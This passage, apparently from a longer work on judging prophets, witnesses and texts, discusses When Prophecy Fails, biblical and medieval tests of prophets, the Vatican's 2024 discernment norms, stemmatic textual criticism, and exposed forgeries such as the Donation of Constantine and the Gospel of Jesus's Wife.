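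Neither the saucers nor the flood came. Early that morning Martin received a message, later known as the Christmas message, saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, the members had avoided publicity before the failure but afterward telephoned newspapers and looked for converts.

Festinger and his fellow psychologists expected some believers to respond to a failed prediction by trying to persuade others. These were people who held a specific belief, had made sacrifices for it that were hard to undo, faced undeniable evidence against it and had other believers to support them. The psychologists thought that persuading others would relieve the conflict between belief and evidence, a kind of conflict Festinger called cognitive dissonance. If they were right, judging prophets by whether their predictions came true might make the most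 committed believers harder to persuade.

*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) uses Festinger's newly opened papers to argue that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. Martin's group had looked for converts long before the predicted flood was due. Charles Laughead, a doctor who followed Martin, had published her messages in a magazine and announced a book of her teachings. Festinger and Schachter's own notes describe a "vigorous attempt to sell those kids", referring to five teenage boys who visited the group.

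*When Prophecy Fails* also interprets similar events differently. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a salesman of cemetery plots, and the book treats this as a sign of how little she did to recruit. On 18 December, after the saucers had failed to arrive at an earlier appointed time, she spent an hour and a half with an air force sergeant, and the book presents this as an example of her energetic recruiting.

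The researchers also interfered. Martin's followers called Riecken "Brother Henry" and believed he had a high spiritual rank. On the night of the failure, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain it and walked out. When he came back and announced that his doubts had vanished, Martin cheered up and wrote the Christmas message. Kelly concludes that Riecken drove these events. Riecken certainly influenced them, but Martin had already begun explaining the failure away before he walked out.

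Kelly gives strong evidence that the group broke up quickly and had recruited earlier, but his claim that members stopped believing is less convincing. His proof that Martin recanted is a 1955 magazine article in which she said she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. Laughead suggested in the same article that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". Both were abandoning the literal prediction, but they were also reinterpreting it in the way Crosby describes.

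Martin went on receiving messages for decades and gained new followers, and the Laugheads later joined her in Latin America to study more of the messages. Kelly checked 24 volumes of her later teachings and found no defense of the flood prediction. So people stopped believing the prediction, but some still believed Martin. Her continued following matters more, because the test is meant to show whom to trust.

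Psychologists have defended the theory but not the book. *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), by Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, replies to a *New Yorker* article on the controversy and does not directly address Kelly's paper. It argues that the theory rests on thousands of later experiments, and that it never predicted that belief would always grow stronger after a failure or stay stronger forever. In one experiment, Christians who read an article denying that Jesus was the son of God and accepted it as genuine came to believe more strongly in his divinity.

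The experiments also have problems. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) discusses a test of the theory with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. People who wrote an essay against their own opinion moved towards the essay's view. The theory predicts that they would move further if they were given more choice about writing it, but they did not. The Harmon-Joneses reply that even the people given little choice felt fairly free. Either way, experiments with essays about tuition fees are weak evidence about people who have given up jobs to wait for a flying saucer.

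Researchers who followed a Pentecostal group and a Baha'i group after failed predictions did not find the surge in recruiting that Festinger had described, and in the Baha'i group membership and enthusiasm both fell. Many scholars still concluded that such groups usually survive. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly argues that these scholars were misled because groups that collapse are harder to find and study afterwards. He finds that even among the published cases, the most common outcome was the end of the group.

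Some groups survive repeated failed predictions. Balch and colleagues studied one whose leader, Leland Jensen, set twenty dates for Armageddon or lesser disasters between 1980 and 1995. Kelly finds that groups do better after a failure if they based the prediction on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, rather than on their leader's own revelations. This fits Crosby's point about Miller, because believers can blame the person who did the calculation and keep trusting the Bible.

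## Judging prophets by doctrine, conduct and examination

Leland Jensen's followers kept trusting him after his predictions failed. Deuteronomy 13:1–5 covers the opposite case, in which a prophet's sign comes true but he then invites the Israelites to worship other gods. They must refuse, because God is using him to test whether they love God, and they must put him to death.

So success at prediction does not entitle a prophet to give any instruction he likes. This makes sense even for people who treat a fulfilled prediction as evidence. Suppose a community thinks the odds are a million to one against the other gods deserving worship, and a sign is a thousand times more likely to come true if the prophet is right about them than if he is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the sign are still a thousand to one against. If the people also believe that God may be testing them, the sign is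 even weaker evidence, because the test would explain how a false prophet could succeed.

One objection to the rule is that it also shuts out a reformer who is right. People can be wrong even when they put the odds of being right at a million to one, so a community can be sure about its god and still be mistaken. If it is, no sign can correct it, and the rule condemns the person who might have done so.

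One can reply that a community has to hold some beliefs fixed while it judges a newcomer, and that these should be the ones it is surest of. The prophet can still criticise everything else. But this works only if the community protects few beliefs. When Jeremiah announced that God would destroy the Jerusalem temple, the priests demanded his death, although he had never told anyone to worship other gods. They had apparently added the temple's safety to the beliefs a prophet could not question. Elders saved him by recalling that the prophet Micah had said much the same a century earlier and had been spared. The Babylonians destroyed the temple some twenty years later.

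### Conduct and money

Doctrine cannot distinguish an honest prophet from a fraud who teaches the accepted faith. Early Christian communities had this problem with travelling apostles and prophets, whom they had to feed and house without knowing much about them. The *Didache* (trans. Kirsopp Lake, 1912), a church manual that scholars often date to around the year 100, gave hosts rules for judging such visitors mainly by their behaviour.

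An apostle could stay one day, or two if necessary, but one who stayed three was a false prophet. When he left, he could take enough bread to reach his next lodging, but if he asked for money he was also a false prophet. A prophet who did not practise what he taught was false even if the teaching was true. Other travellers could stay two or three days, and anyone who wanted to settle had to work for a living.

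People could apply these rules without knowing any theology, by counting the days a prophet stayed and noticing whether he asked for money. The rules also made fraud less profitable by limiting a visitor to two nights' lodging and some bread. But a fraud who wanted followers more than money could obey every rule. A patient fraud could too, and still profit, because a true prophet who settled in a community was entitled to its support. In the second century, the satirist Lucian described a man named Peregrinus who profited greatly from Christians' generosity, though Lucian was mocking the Christians, so the details may be unfair.

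The manual also forbids people to test a prophet who is speaking "in a spirit", and calls this an unforgivable sin. The ban may protect a genuine prophet from hecklers, but it also protects a fraud when questions would be most useful. Hearers were still to ignore a prophet who asked for money while speaking in the spirit, unless he wanted it for others in need, and they could examine how he lived once he had stopped speaking. But a host had nothing to compare a prophet's message with, whereas hadith critics who doubted a transmitter's uprightness could still check his reports against other people's.

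### Hair and fringes at Mari

Kings could have prophets examined more formally. Zimri-Lim, who ruled until about 1760 BCE, was the last king of Mari, a city on the Euphrates in what is now Syria. Nissinen (2003), in *Prophets and Prophecy in the Ancient Near East*, translates letters in which officials and royal women told him what prophets had said. They often enclosed some of the prophet's hair and a fringe from his or her garment. These stood in for the prophet while a diviner examined a sheep's entrails to check whether the message was sound.

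Nissinen thinks this did not mean the court looked down on prophets. Messages passed through several people, and someone could misunderstand or distort them. When a prophetess named Hubatum warned that a wind would rise against the land, a priest wrote down her words and supplied her hair and fringe. An official then forwarded them and wrote in a covering note that the priest's tablet contained her complete report.

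Some checks tested only whether a person had really had the dream. A woman named Ayala dreamed that two women were quarrelling at a temple gate. The person who reported this had already consulted the behaviour of birds and concluded that Ayala really had seen the dream, but that left open what it meant and whether a god had sent it. A good reputation could take the place of an examination. In another case, an official took no hair from a dreamer for examination because the man was reliable, but still asked the king to look into the dream.

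The entrails had one advantage as a check because a prophet's eloquence could not affect them. But if reading them was no more accurate than tossing a coin, a message that passed was no more likely to be true than before the check. Prophets also encouraged Zimri-Lim in his war against Hammurabi of Babylon, who later destroyed Mari.

### Gerson's six questions

Christian theologians developed their own examination in the late Middle Ages. WashU's summary of a book by Wendy Love Anderson links this to the growing part that visionaries played in reform movements, military campaigns and disputes over who was pope. The best-known examiner was Jean Gerson, chancellor of the University of Paris. According to Edwards's *How to Deal with the Restless Dead*, Gerson wrote his first treatise on the subject in 1401 to guide his brother, a monk. In the treatise, Gerson compares a revelation to a gold coin,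 which people test for its weight, flexibility, durability, stamp and colour. The matching qualities in a revelation are humility, discretion, patience, truth and charity.

Gerson returned to the subject in 1415 at the Council of Constance, which was discussing the sainthood of Bridget of Sweden, a noblewoman who had reported hundreds of visions. In *De probatione spirituum* ("On the Testing of Spirits"), he says it would be disgraceful for the council to approve false visions. But rejecting visions that several nations already accepted could damage people's faith, and even silence was risky because the matter was public. He had not yet found a satisfactory middle course.

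Gerson put his questions into a line of Latin verse so that examiners could remember them:

- **Who** has the revelation? The examiner asks whether the person is of sound mind, new to religious enthusiasm, or rich or poor. Gerson feared pride in the rich and invention in the poor.
- **What** does it contain? Every statement must be true, down to the smallest. If scripture or ordinary reasoning could have supplied the content, there is no need to credit a revelation.
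- **Why** did it supposedly happen? A purpose that looks good at first may lead to scandal later.
- **To whom** does the visionary turn for advice? The adviser should be stern, not admiring, and should see whether the visionary accepts correction.
- **How** does the visionary live?
- **Where** does the revelation come from? It could be God, a good angel, an evil angel or the visionary's own mind.

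An examiner can investigate the first five by asking and observing, but has to infer the answer to the last. Gerson warns that one sign, or a few, will mislead, so the examiner should combine many. He also warns that a lying spirit may tell a thousand truths to slip in one falsehood. This is the same danger as in Deuteronomy 13, and it means that no record of accuracy, however long, could prove a visionary genuine. Gerson accepts something close to this, saying that human skill can hardly supply a general and infallible rule for particular cases, and that a reliable judgement requires a gift from the Holy Spirit.

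He also thought the ideal examiner would know theology and have personal experience of contemplation, as a good doctor needs both medical learning and practice. But if only an experienced contemplative can judge a visionary, others must first work out who the experienced contemplatives are, which is the same difficulty as in Plato's *Charmides*.

Gerson's tests favour people who distrust their own visions. He tells approvingly of a holy man who, when the devil appeared to him disguised as Christ, covered his eyes and shouted that he did not want to see Christ in this life. Anyone who felt bound to deliver a message publicly would find it harder to look humble, and a woman would find it harder still. Edwards notes that Gerson considered women's visions especially suspect and wanted educated clergymen to do the examining.

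### Three verdicts on Joan of Arc

Early in 1429 Joan of Arc, a peasant of about seventeen, told Charles VII of France that God had sent her to free Orléans from an English siege. Charles had theologians question her at Poitiers. According to jeanne-darc.info's *The examination at Poitiers*, Poitiers was the only major French centre of theology still loyal to him, and most of what she said there is unknown.

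The surviving *Conclusion of the Theologians at Poitiers* begins with the king's need for help. It reports that Charles had kept Joan near him for six weeks, that people of all kinds had talked with her, and that nobody had found any evil in her. When he asked for a sign, she replied that she would give it at Orléans and nowhere else. The theologians therefore advised him to let her go there with his soldiers. They left the question of whether God had sent her to be judged by what happened at Orléans. The English abandoned the siege nine days after she arrived.

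Her enemies captured her in 1430 and sold her to the English, whose king also claimed the French throne. Pierre Cauchon, a bishop who served the English government, put her on trial at Rouen. The University of Paris, in a city the English side held, advised the court that her visions were false or came from devils. The court condemned her as a relapsed heretic, and she was burned at the stake on 30 May 1431.

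By 1450 Charles had recovered both cities, and owing his coronation to a convicted heretic was a liability, so he ordered an inquiry. At the request of Joan's family, the pope then authorised a new court, which in 1456 annulled the condemnation because of fraud and errors of fact and law. Murray (1902), who edited the documents in English, emphasises that the witnesses testified under oath. Witnesses under oath could still forget, though, and by then it was also safer to say they had. Jean de Mailly, bishop of Noyon, had sat beside Cauchon at a public sermon against Joan, but in jeanne-darc.info's *Depositions in Paris 1455–6* he says he does not recall attending the trial or giving an opinion.

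All three verdicts suited whoever controlled the city where the panel met. If a panel would have reached the same verdict whether or not God had spoken to Joan, its verdict is no evidence about her voices. Parts of the findings are still informative. The theologians at Poitiers did not give the endorsement that would have helped Charles most, which suggests some independence. The judges of 1456 could compare the trial record with the accounts of surviving participants.

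The panels also answered different questions. The panel at Poitiers considered whether the king might use Joan's help, the one at Rouen whether she was a heretic, and the one in 1456 whether her trial had been lawful. The judges of 1456 did not rule that her voices came from God, so one cannot count their verdict and the one from Poitiers as two rulings in favor of the voices.

### Permission without certification

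The theologians at Poitiers permitted limited reliance on Joan without certifying her. Certifying a source means vouching that it is what it claims to be, which gives people a reason to believe its other claims too. Limited reliance only requires judging that a particular use of the source carries an acceptable risk. Charles could therefore send Joan to Orléans without accepting everything her voices might say about the succession or the Church.

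The Catholic Church made this distinction its general policy in May 2024, when the Vatican's Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith replaced its 1978 rules with *Norms for Proceeding in the Discernment of Alleged Supernatural Phenomena*, which cover visions, messages, weeping statues and similar events. Under the old rules, bishops had worked towards declaring an event supernatural or not. The Church had officially settled no more than six cases since 1950.

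*Open to mystery, caring for the faith of simple people*, a Vatican commentary (Tornielli, 2024), acknowledges that the Church had also contradicted itself. In 1956 a bishop ruled that visions reported in Amsterdam were not supernatural, and Rome agreed. In 2002 a later bishop declared them supernatural, and in 2020 another bishop restored the negative judgement at Rome's request.

A local bishop now investigates with a commission that includes a theologian, a canon lawyer and an expert suited to the case, none of them involved with the people under examination. They consider the visionary's honesty and mental health, the doctrine of any messages, the effects on believers, and whether anyone is seeking money, fame or power. The bishop then proposes one of six conclusions, and the Dicastery must approve it before he announces it.

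| Conclusion | What it means in practice |
|---|---|
| *Nihil obstat* ("nothing stands in the way") | There are good signs and no serious risks so far, and the bishop may promote the devotion |
| *Prae oculis habeatur* ("keep it in view") | There are good signs but also some confusion or risk, and the bishop must look further |
| *Curatur* ("manage it") | There are significant problems, but the devotion is widespread and does some good, so the bishop neither bans nor encourages it |
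| *Sub mandato* ("under mandate") | People are misusing the event, so the bishop or a delegate takes charge |
| *Prohibetur et obstruatur* ("forbidden and blocked") | The risks are very serious, and the bishop publicly forbids people to take part |
| *Declaratio de non supernaturalitate* | The bishop declares, on proven facts, that the event is not supernatural |

None of the six declares an event supernatural. Only the pope can authorise an exception, and even after a *nihil obstat* no Catholic has to believe in the event.

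The best-known decision so far concerns Medjugorje in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where six young people began reporting visions of Mary in 1981. In September 2024 the Vatican approved a *nihil obstat* for the devotion there without ruling on the visions, and stressed that pilgrims should not go to meet the visionaries. In November 2025 it authorised a French bishop to declare that visions of Jesus reported at Dozulé in the 1970s were not supernatural. The published objections were largely doctrinal, including one to a promise of salvation for those who came to repent at a giant cross. The norms' examples of grounds for such a declaration are a visionary who confesses to lying and evidence of fabrication, so the Dozulé decision seems to stretch the category.

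A *nihil obstat* is easier to justify than a declaration that God caused something, but it is weaker evidence about the source. Good effects on believers do not show where a vision came from, because a mistaken vision may also lead people to pray or give to charity. The rule for *curatur* lets a doubtful devotion escape a ban partly because it has already spread, which rewards whoever gathers a following before the bishop acts. Many pilgrims will probably take permission as endorsement, although bishops must tell them not to.

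Maimonides forbade people to keep testing a prophet who had proved himself. By contrast, the Dicastery's norms require the bishop to keep watching whatever the decision, and they allow Rome to intervene again if circumstances change. Withdrawing a permission is also less embarrassing than withdrawing a certificate that an event came from God, because nobody has to explain why the event no longer qualifies as divine.

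## Shared errors in copies and forgeries

Gerson could question a living visionary, but an editor of Seneca has only copies of copies. All of them contain mistakes, and nobody ever checked them against what Seneca wrote. *Textkritik* (Maas, 1927), a short treatise on editing Greek and Latin authors, defines the editor's task as producing a text as close as possible to the lost original.

Earlier editors often printed the version people already knew, followed the oldest copy, or went with the majority. Maas calls all three practices arbitrary. The method he prefers is usually named after Karl Lachmann (1793–1851), a German classicist famous for his edition of Lucretius. But Lachmann never wrote a guide to it, according to a University of Zurich introduction to the subject, and many scholars contributed to it over roughly a century. Its main principle is that only mistakes show which copies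 belong together. The French medievalist Gaston Paris was probably the first to apply this principle systematically, in 1872.

### Four copies of a chronicle

Suppose a monk's chronicle survives in four copies, A, B, C and D. An editor compares them word by word and finds hundreds of spelling differences, plus six differences that matter.

| Passage | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven lines about a flood | Present | Missing | Missing | Missing |
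| Farms that burned down | Six names | Six names | Four names | Four names |
| Who rebuilt the barn | Walter the smith | Walter the smith | Walter the (hole in the page) | Walter the |
| The abbey's debts | Missing | Present | Present | Present |
| Year of the bishop's visit | Present | Missing | Present | Present |
| What the abbot bought | A hobby | A horse | A horse | A horse |

Copies B, C and D all lack the same eleven lines. If nothing in the wording there would make a copyist skip ahead, three copyists are very unlikely to have left out exactly those lines independently. This shared error suggests that all three descend from a copy that already lacked them.

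D omits the same two farms as C, and it breaks off after "Walter the", where C has a hole. D's copyist was evidently working from C. D can therefore add nothing to C, so the editor discards it unless C has since lost pages that D preserves.

Physical traces like the hole are especially good evidence. In the *Handbook of Stemmatology* (Roelli, 2020), Paolo Trovato repeats a famous example from two manuscripts of Euripides. A speck of straw had stuck to one manuscript, and the copyist of the other mistook it for punctuation and copied it. The straw came off in 1960 under the heat of a scholar's lamp.

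B and C each contain something that the other lacks and that no copyist could have guessed, so neither comes from the other. Both must descend from a lost copy, which editors would call α. A includes the flood, so it does not come from α, and α had the abbey's debts, so it did not come from A. The editor can now draw the stemma, a family tree of the surviving copies:

```
      original
      /      \
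     A        α
             / \
            B   C
                |
                D
```

The editor can use the stemma to work out most of what α contained. Where B and C agree, they preserve α's wording. Where they differ and one of them agrees with A, that one preserves α's wording and the other contains an error.

The remaining disagreement is over what the abbot bought. Three copies have "horse" and one has "hobby", an old word for a small riding horse. D derives from C, and B and C derive from α, so the three count as only one source for "horse", against one for "hobby". A copyist who did not know the word "hobby" might well have replaced it with "horse", but one who saw "horse" had little reason to write "hobby". The editor therefore prints "hobby".

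Maas states the principle more strongly, saying that a hundred manuscripts that all go back to one carry less weight than that one, and no more than a single manuscript from outside the group. The hundred are like the followers of Goldman's guru, except that an editor can often prove which manuscript was copied from which. A copy's age matters less than its independence, so manuscript A could be the youngest of the four and still carry as much weight as the other three together.

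### Why only mistakes count

The four copies also agree in thousands of places where all of them are right. This agreement does not show how the copies are related, because several people can each copy a sentence correctly from different sources.

A rough calculation shows why a shared mistake is better evidence of a common source than a shared correct reading. Let p be the chance that a copyist makes a particular mistake at a particular place. Two copyists working from separate, correct manuscripts will both make it with probability p². If both faithfully copy the same earlier manuscript, their copies will both contain the mistake whenever that manuscript does, which has probability p. The shared mistake is therefore p/p², or 1/p, times as likely if the copies have a common ancestor. For a mistake that one copyist in a thousand would make, this ratio is 1,000. For the correct reading, the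 ratio is (1 − p)/(1 − p)², or about 1.001.

A mistake that one copyist in five would make gives a ratio of only 5, so editors look for unusual errors. Copyists can make the same common slip independently, just as Knight and Leveson's students put the same faults into their programs. The error should also be hard to correct, because if one copyist repairs an obvious slip, that copy will seem to belong to a different family.

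In his chapter of Roelli's handbook, Paolo Chiesa illustrates this with Seneca's satire on the dead emperor Claudius, which survives in three main manuscripts. Two of them have the senseless *actibus* ("acts") where Seneca wrote *ac talibus* ("and such"), which is good evidence that they share an ancestor. The same two have *nimium* ("too much") instead of *mimum* ("mime"). Chiesa gives this second error little weight, because any copyist might replace a rare word with a common one that looks similar.

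Errors that show how manuscripts are related can be scarce. Marchetti studied five pairs of manuscripts of Dante's *Commedia* in which both the copy and its model survive. According to Trovato, these professional copyists introduced about one new significant error every 800 lines. Editors of a short poem may therefore find too few such errors to draw a stemma.

### Choosing the harder reading

Editors often prefer the harder reading, as with the hobby, because copyists tend to replace the unusual with the familiar. Schacht's argument that people extended isnads backwards also depends on which direction of change is more likely.

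Sometimes every copy has a different wording at the same place. The Italian scholar Gianfranco Contini suggested that one difficult word in the original may explain all the differences, because each copyist struggled with it and dealt with it differently. That word may not survive in any copy.

The rule can mislead because mistakes can also be hard to understand. If a copyist had written that the abbot bought a "hoppy", that reading would be harder than "hobby" but wrong. Maas therefore judges readings by sense and style first. He asks which reading better explains the others only when two are about equally good.

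### When every copy is wrong

Where A and α agree, the editor has recovered the text of the archetype, the latest common ancestor of all surviving copies. The archetype may be centuries younger than the original, much as the common link of a hadith may have lived long after the Prophet.

All three main manuscripts of Seneca's satire have a form of *fama* ("fame") where Seneca must have written *Faba*, the name of a vulgar stage show that medieval copyists would not have known. The mistake must already have been in the archetype, the lost copy from which the surviving manuscripts descend. Editors correct it by conjecture, working out what the author probably wrote without support from any copy. But they cannot restore the long passage missing from every manuscript between the seventh and eighth chapters. Editors print a dagger beside a corrupt passage they cannot repair.

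Maas thinks it does much more harm to overlook a corrupt passage than to challenge a sound one, because a bad conjecture provokes someone to refute it and readers then understand the passage better. This may be true of scholars who read the notes at the foot of the page, but people who read the book in translation see only the conjecture.

Ancient papyri can sometimes be used to test editors' conjectures, because they can preserve a passage in a form older than the archetype. Maas reports that new finds had confirmed many brilliant conjectures. But almost every papyrus also brought surprises, and even the best editors of the most familiar authors had missed errors, suspected sound passages and accepted false corrections. He cannot say how often conjectures succeed because, to his regret, nobody had compiled the results.

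### Copyists who used two models

The method assumes that each copyist followed one manuscript, but many followed two. Maas doubts they often worked with both open, since that would have been laborious. He thinks a reader more often noted another manuscript's wording in the margin, and the next copyist sometimes followed the text and sometimes the note.

The result is a copy with some, but not all, of the errors of each of two families. Chiesa points out that if its copyist was intelligent and chose well, hardly any errors will remain. An editor may then mistake it for the best copy, or even for the ancestor of the others, when it is the most derivative of all.

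Maas wrote that nobody had found a cure for this, and that the strict method fails wherever it occurs. But he also noted that gaps and obvious blunders pass easily from a model to its copy, while copyists hardly ever import them from a second manuscript. Editors can therefore use such errors to identify the model a copyist mainly used.

The French scholar Jacques Froger proposed counting the errors instead. If fifteen errors supported one grouping of the copies and one supported an incompatible grouping, he gave the first a probability of 15/16, or about 94%. That figure is only the share of errors that support the first grouping. It would be a probability only if all sixteen errors were equally good evidence, but one shared gap of eleven lines can be stronger evidence than fifteen common slips.

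Editors face a different problem when the author revised the work. Ariosto published three versions of his poem *Orlando Furioso*, in 1516, 1521 and 1532, so two conflicting readings may both be his. An editor has to treat the versions as separate works, because combining them would produce a poem that Ariosto never wrote.

### Bédier's objection

If a stemma has three branches, the editor has to accept a reading that two of them share against the third. With only two branches, there is no majority when they disagree, so the editor chooses. Joseph Bédier, a pupil of Gaston Paris, noticed that editors nearly always ended up with two branches. According to Trovato, 105 of the 110 stemmas of French texts that Bédier examined had two.

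Bédier suspected that editors unconsciously preferred trees that left them free to choose. His own 1890 edition of a short medieval poem, the *Lai de l'ombre*, had a tree with two branches, and Paris proposed three in a review. When Bédier edited the poem again in 1913, he gave up on reconstructing the original. He advised editors to print one good manuscript and correct only its most glaring mistakes.

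The best reply is that trees lose branches when manuscripts are lost. Trovato and Guidi took a tree of printed editions of Sannazaro's *Arcadia*, which had three branches and about thirty members, and deleted between 10% and 90% of the editions. Small losses changed little. With losses of 70% or more, the chance that only two branches would remain was at least 60% in the cases they studied, and both often came from a single original branch.

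Losses on this scale are realistic. For a set of early printed books whose print runs are known, Trovato reports that between 73% and 100% of the copies have disappeared. Critics object that printed editions do not multiply as manuscripts do, but Michael Weitzman had already simulated a manuscript tradition in the 1980s. In his example, three lines of descent in 1287 had fallen to two by 1500. *On the transmission of texts* (2025) also simulates traditions, and derives the stemmas that an editor would reconstruct from the surviving copies.

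This shows that honest editors should expect many trees with two branches, but it does not fully explain Bédier's count. A 60% chance would produce about 66 such trees out of 110, and he counted 105. Heavier losses might explain the rest, but so might editors' bias or the shortage of clear errors near the top of a tree.

Editors with two branches still have to choose between them, but they can at least give reasons, as with the hobby, and other scholars can dispute them. Bédier's alternative also requires the editor to choose a good manuscript, and then to print mistakes that the other copies could have corrected. Bédier did not always follow his own advice. For his 1921 edition of the *Song of Roland*, he relied on a stemma with two branches and called it true.

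### Manuscripts with a known family tree

Nobody can check a proposed stemma of Seneca's manuscripts against the true one, so researchers created traditions whose true stemma they knew. Volunteers copied a text by hand, other volunteers copied the copies, and the organisers recorded who had copied what. The best-known sets are Parzival, from an English translation of a medieval German romance; Notre Besoin, from the French translation of an essay by the Swedish writer Stig Dagerman; and Heinrichi, from an old Finnish poem about the killing of a bishop. The sets range from about a dozen copies to more than sixty, and the organisers withheld some copies to imitate the loss of manuscripts.

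The University of Helsinki hosted an open competition to reconstruct such trees by computer and has published data together with the correct answers. In 2009, Teemu Roos and Tuomas Heikkilä compared the available methods on all three data sets. Several of the methods came from biology, where researchers reconstruct the descent of species from their DNA. Some of these look for the tree that requires the fewest changes, and others join the copies that differ least. Roos and Heikkilä's own program looks for the tree that allows the shortest description of all the texts.

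Each program earned credit when its tree agreed with the true tree about which of two copies was closer to a third. The better programs got most of these comparisons right, but none recovered the whole tree of Heinrichi, the largest set. A general-purpose program that compares files by how well they compress did relatively badly on that set.

Most of the programs also have a limitation that the score does not reflect, which is that they produce a tree without a root. Such a tree groups the copies but does not show where the original belongs, so an editor still has to decide which readings are mistakes. Many programs also place every surviving copy at the tip of a branch, so they could not show that D came from C. Roos and Zou's 2011 program Semstem can place one surviving copy above another. By 2015 researchers were also using artificial traditions to test programs that reconstruct the wording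 of the lost text.

Editors now use such tools on real manuscripts. *A digital perspective on the role of a stemma in material-philological transmission* (2025), a study of an Old Norse saga, converts shared readings into numbers and analyzes them with a biology program designed for DNA. *Stemma* (2026) adapts the idea to trace descent among AI language models.

A good score on the artificial sets is only moderate evidence that a program will work on a real tradition. A volunteer with a few pages to copy has little reason to improve them, whereas a medieval copyist might correct the grammar, soften the theology or update the vocabulary. Real traditions also involved many more copyists.

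### Valla and the Donation of Constantine

Copyists usually try to reproduce what is in front of them. A forger has to imitate a period he may know badly, and his ignorance of it can expose the forgery.

The Donation of Constantine was supposedly a decree in which the emperor Constantine, who died in 337, thanked Pope Sylvester for curing him of leprosy. RedeemTV's *Church History's Biggest Hoax* lists what Constantine gave in return, including authority over the churches of Alexandria, Antioch, Jerusalem and Constantinople, lands from Judea to Italy, and the Lateran palace in Rome. Almost everyone accepted the document from the ninth century to the fifteenth. Nicholas of Cusa, a German churchman, exposed it as a forgery in 1433, but people remember the attack that the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla wrote in 1440.

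Valla's treatise, which Christopher Coleman translated in 1922 as *Discourse on the Forgery of the Alleged Donation of Constantine*, combines arguments from history and from language. Valla argued that if Constantine had handed over the western empire, its administration would have changed and somebody at the time would have mentioned it, but he found no evidence of either. He also objected that the decree refers to Constantinople as one of the great churches, although Constantine had supposedly issued it before he founded the city.

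The encyclopaedia article *Lorenzo Valla* describes Valla's arguments about the decree's language. The decree mentions satraps, who were Persian governors, and Valla thought no Roman of Constantine's time would have used the word for his own officials. He also found the Latin far too poor for such an important document. For example, it switches between "we have proclaimed" and "we decree".

These arguments are not equally strong. A careless clerk or a later copyist may have introduced the bad Latin, and a copyist could also have added a single odd word. The lack of evidence is a stronger argument because the event would have been so public, and al-Khatib al-Baghdadi had already treated silence about a public event as a sign of a false report. The reference to Constantinople is also hard to dismiss, and it does not depend on judgments about Latin style.

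Valla had a political motive, since he served King Alfonso of Aragon, an enemy of Pope Eugenius IV. *Lorenzo Valla and the Donation of Constantine*, a reappraisal of the treatise, also calls it "sometimes a rambling collage" of loosely connected arguments. But a reader who knew Latin and some Roman history could check what Valla said, so his motive matters much less than a witness's would. According to *Lorenzo Valla Proves that the Donation of Constantine is a Forgery*, Church opposition kept the work out of print until Ulrich von Hutten's edition of 1517, after which it became popular among Protestants.

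### The "Gospel of Jesus's Wife"

In September 2012, Karen King, a historian of Christianity at Harvard, announced in Rome that she had a papyrus fragment in Coptic, a language of ancient Egypt, in which Jesus speaks of "my wife". The fragment contained 33 words, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Inside Story of a Controversial New Text About Jesus*. King presented it as evidence of what some early Christians had believed, not as proof that Jesus had married.

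The Text & Canon Institute reports that two leading Coptic specialists, Bentley Layton and Stephen Emmel, reviewed King's article for a Harvard journal before the announcement and judged the papyrus a probable forgery.

Laboratory tests seemed to support King. They found that the papyrus was old and that the ink could be too, according to ArtsJournal's *Secrets And Lies*. In April 2014, MPR News ran the headline *No evidence of forgery in 'Gospel of Jesus' Wife'*, and King said she hoped that scholars could now move on to what the fragment meant.

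The headline reported the laboratory results accurately, but they were weak evidence. The tests would have caught a forger who used modern paper or ink, but a more careful one could buy a blank scrap of old papyrus and make ink from soot, as ancient scribes did. According to Publishers Weekly's *Veritas*, carbon dating put the papyrus in the Middle Ages, so the text could be much younger than King had first supposed.

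#### A misprint and an extra word

The text itself revealed the forgery. Nearly all of it also appears in the Gospel of Thomas, an ancient collection of sayings of Jesus. Michael Grondin put an edition of that gospel online in 1997, with an English translation under each Coptic word. Andrew Bernhard, an independent researcher, explains in *Back to the Forgery of the Gospel of Jesus Wife* that someone who knew little Coptic could have copied phrases from this edition, changed a few pronouns and added the words for "Mary" and "my wife".

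The fragment also repeats a misprint, a missing letter, from a version of Grondin's edition. An ancient copyist could have dropped the same letter, so the shared error would prove little on its own. But somebody could have assembled the fragment's text almost entirely from Grondin's phrases, which makes a coincidence much harder to believe.

In 2015 King published the English translation that the papyrus's owner had given her. Bernhard (2015), in *The Gospel of Jesus' Wife*, compared it with Grondin's and found that all seven of its lines with more than one word depended on Grondin's. In the first line, both translations have the word "for" in the same place, although nothing on the papyrus corresponds to it.

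An honest owner who could not read Coptic might have used Grondin's edition to decipher a real fragment, which would explain the extra "for" but not why the papyrus has Grondin's misprint.

The same owner had also given King a fragment of the Gospel of John. In 2014 Christian Askeland showed that this was a forgery, as Bible History Daily recounts. Its text followed every second line of a manuscript published in 1924, with the same line breaks.

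#### Who owned it

The owner, whom King had promised anonymity, said he had bought the papyrus from Hans-Ulrich Laukamp, a German car-parts executive. Laukamp had supposedly shown several papyri to the Egyptologist Peter Munro in 1982. Laukamp and Munro had died by the time of the announcement. In *The Unbelievable Tale of Jesus's Wife*, the journalist Ariel Sabar (2016) investigated this story using public records and interviews in Germany and Florida.

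Sabar identified the owner as Walter Fritz, a German living in Florida who had studied Egyptology and once traded in antiquities. The Christian Century's review of Sabar's later book on the case adds that Fritz had a forged diploma in Egyptology and that King had never looked into his background. After Sabar's article appeared, King said that the new information "tips the balance" towards forgery, according to a note above Smithsonian magazine's original story.

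Most specialists had decided years earlier, from the text itself. Outsiders could not easily judge that evidence because few people read Coptic, but anyone can understand what a forged diploma suggests about its owner. A hadith critic would have examined the owner first and accepted nothing from a man whose name was being withheld.

Sabar's discoveries do not prove who wrote the text, and Fritz has not admitted to forging it. Honest and dishonest people alike can own either a fake or a genuine text. The misprint and the borrowed phrases remain the better evidence that the fragment is modern, because they do not depend on the owner's character.

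## Admitting experts to court

People who read about the papyrus could wait for the specialists to settle their argument, but a jury has to reach a verdict at the end of the trial, often after two specialists have contradicted each other.

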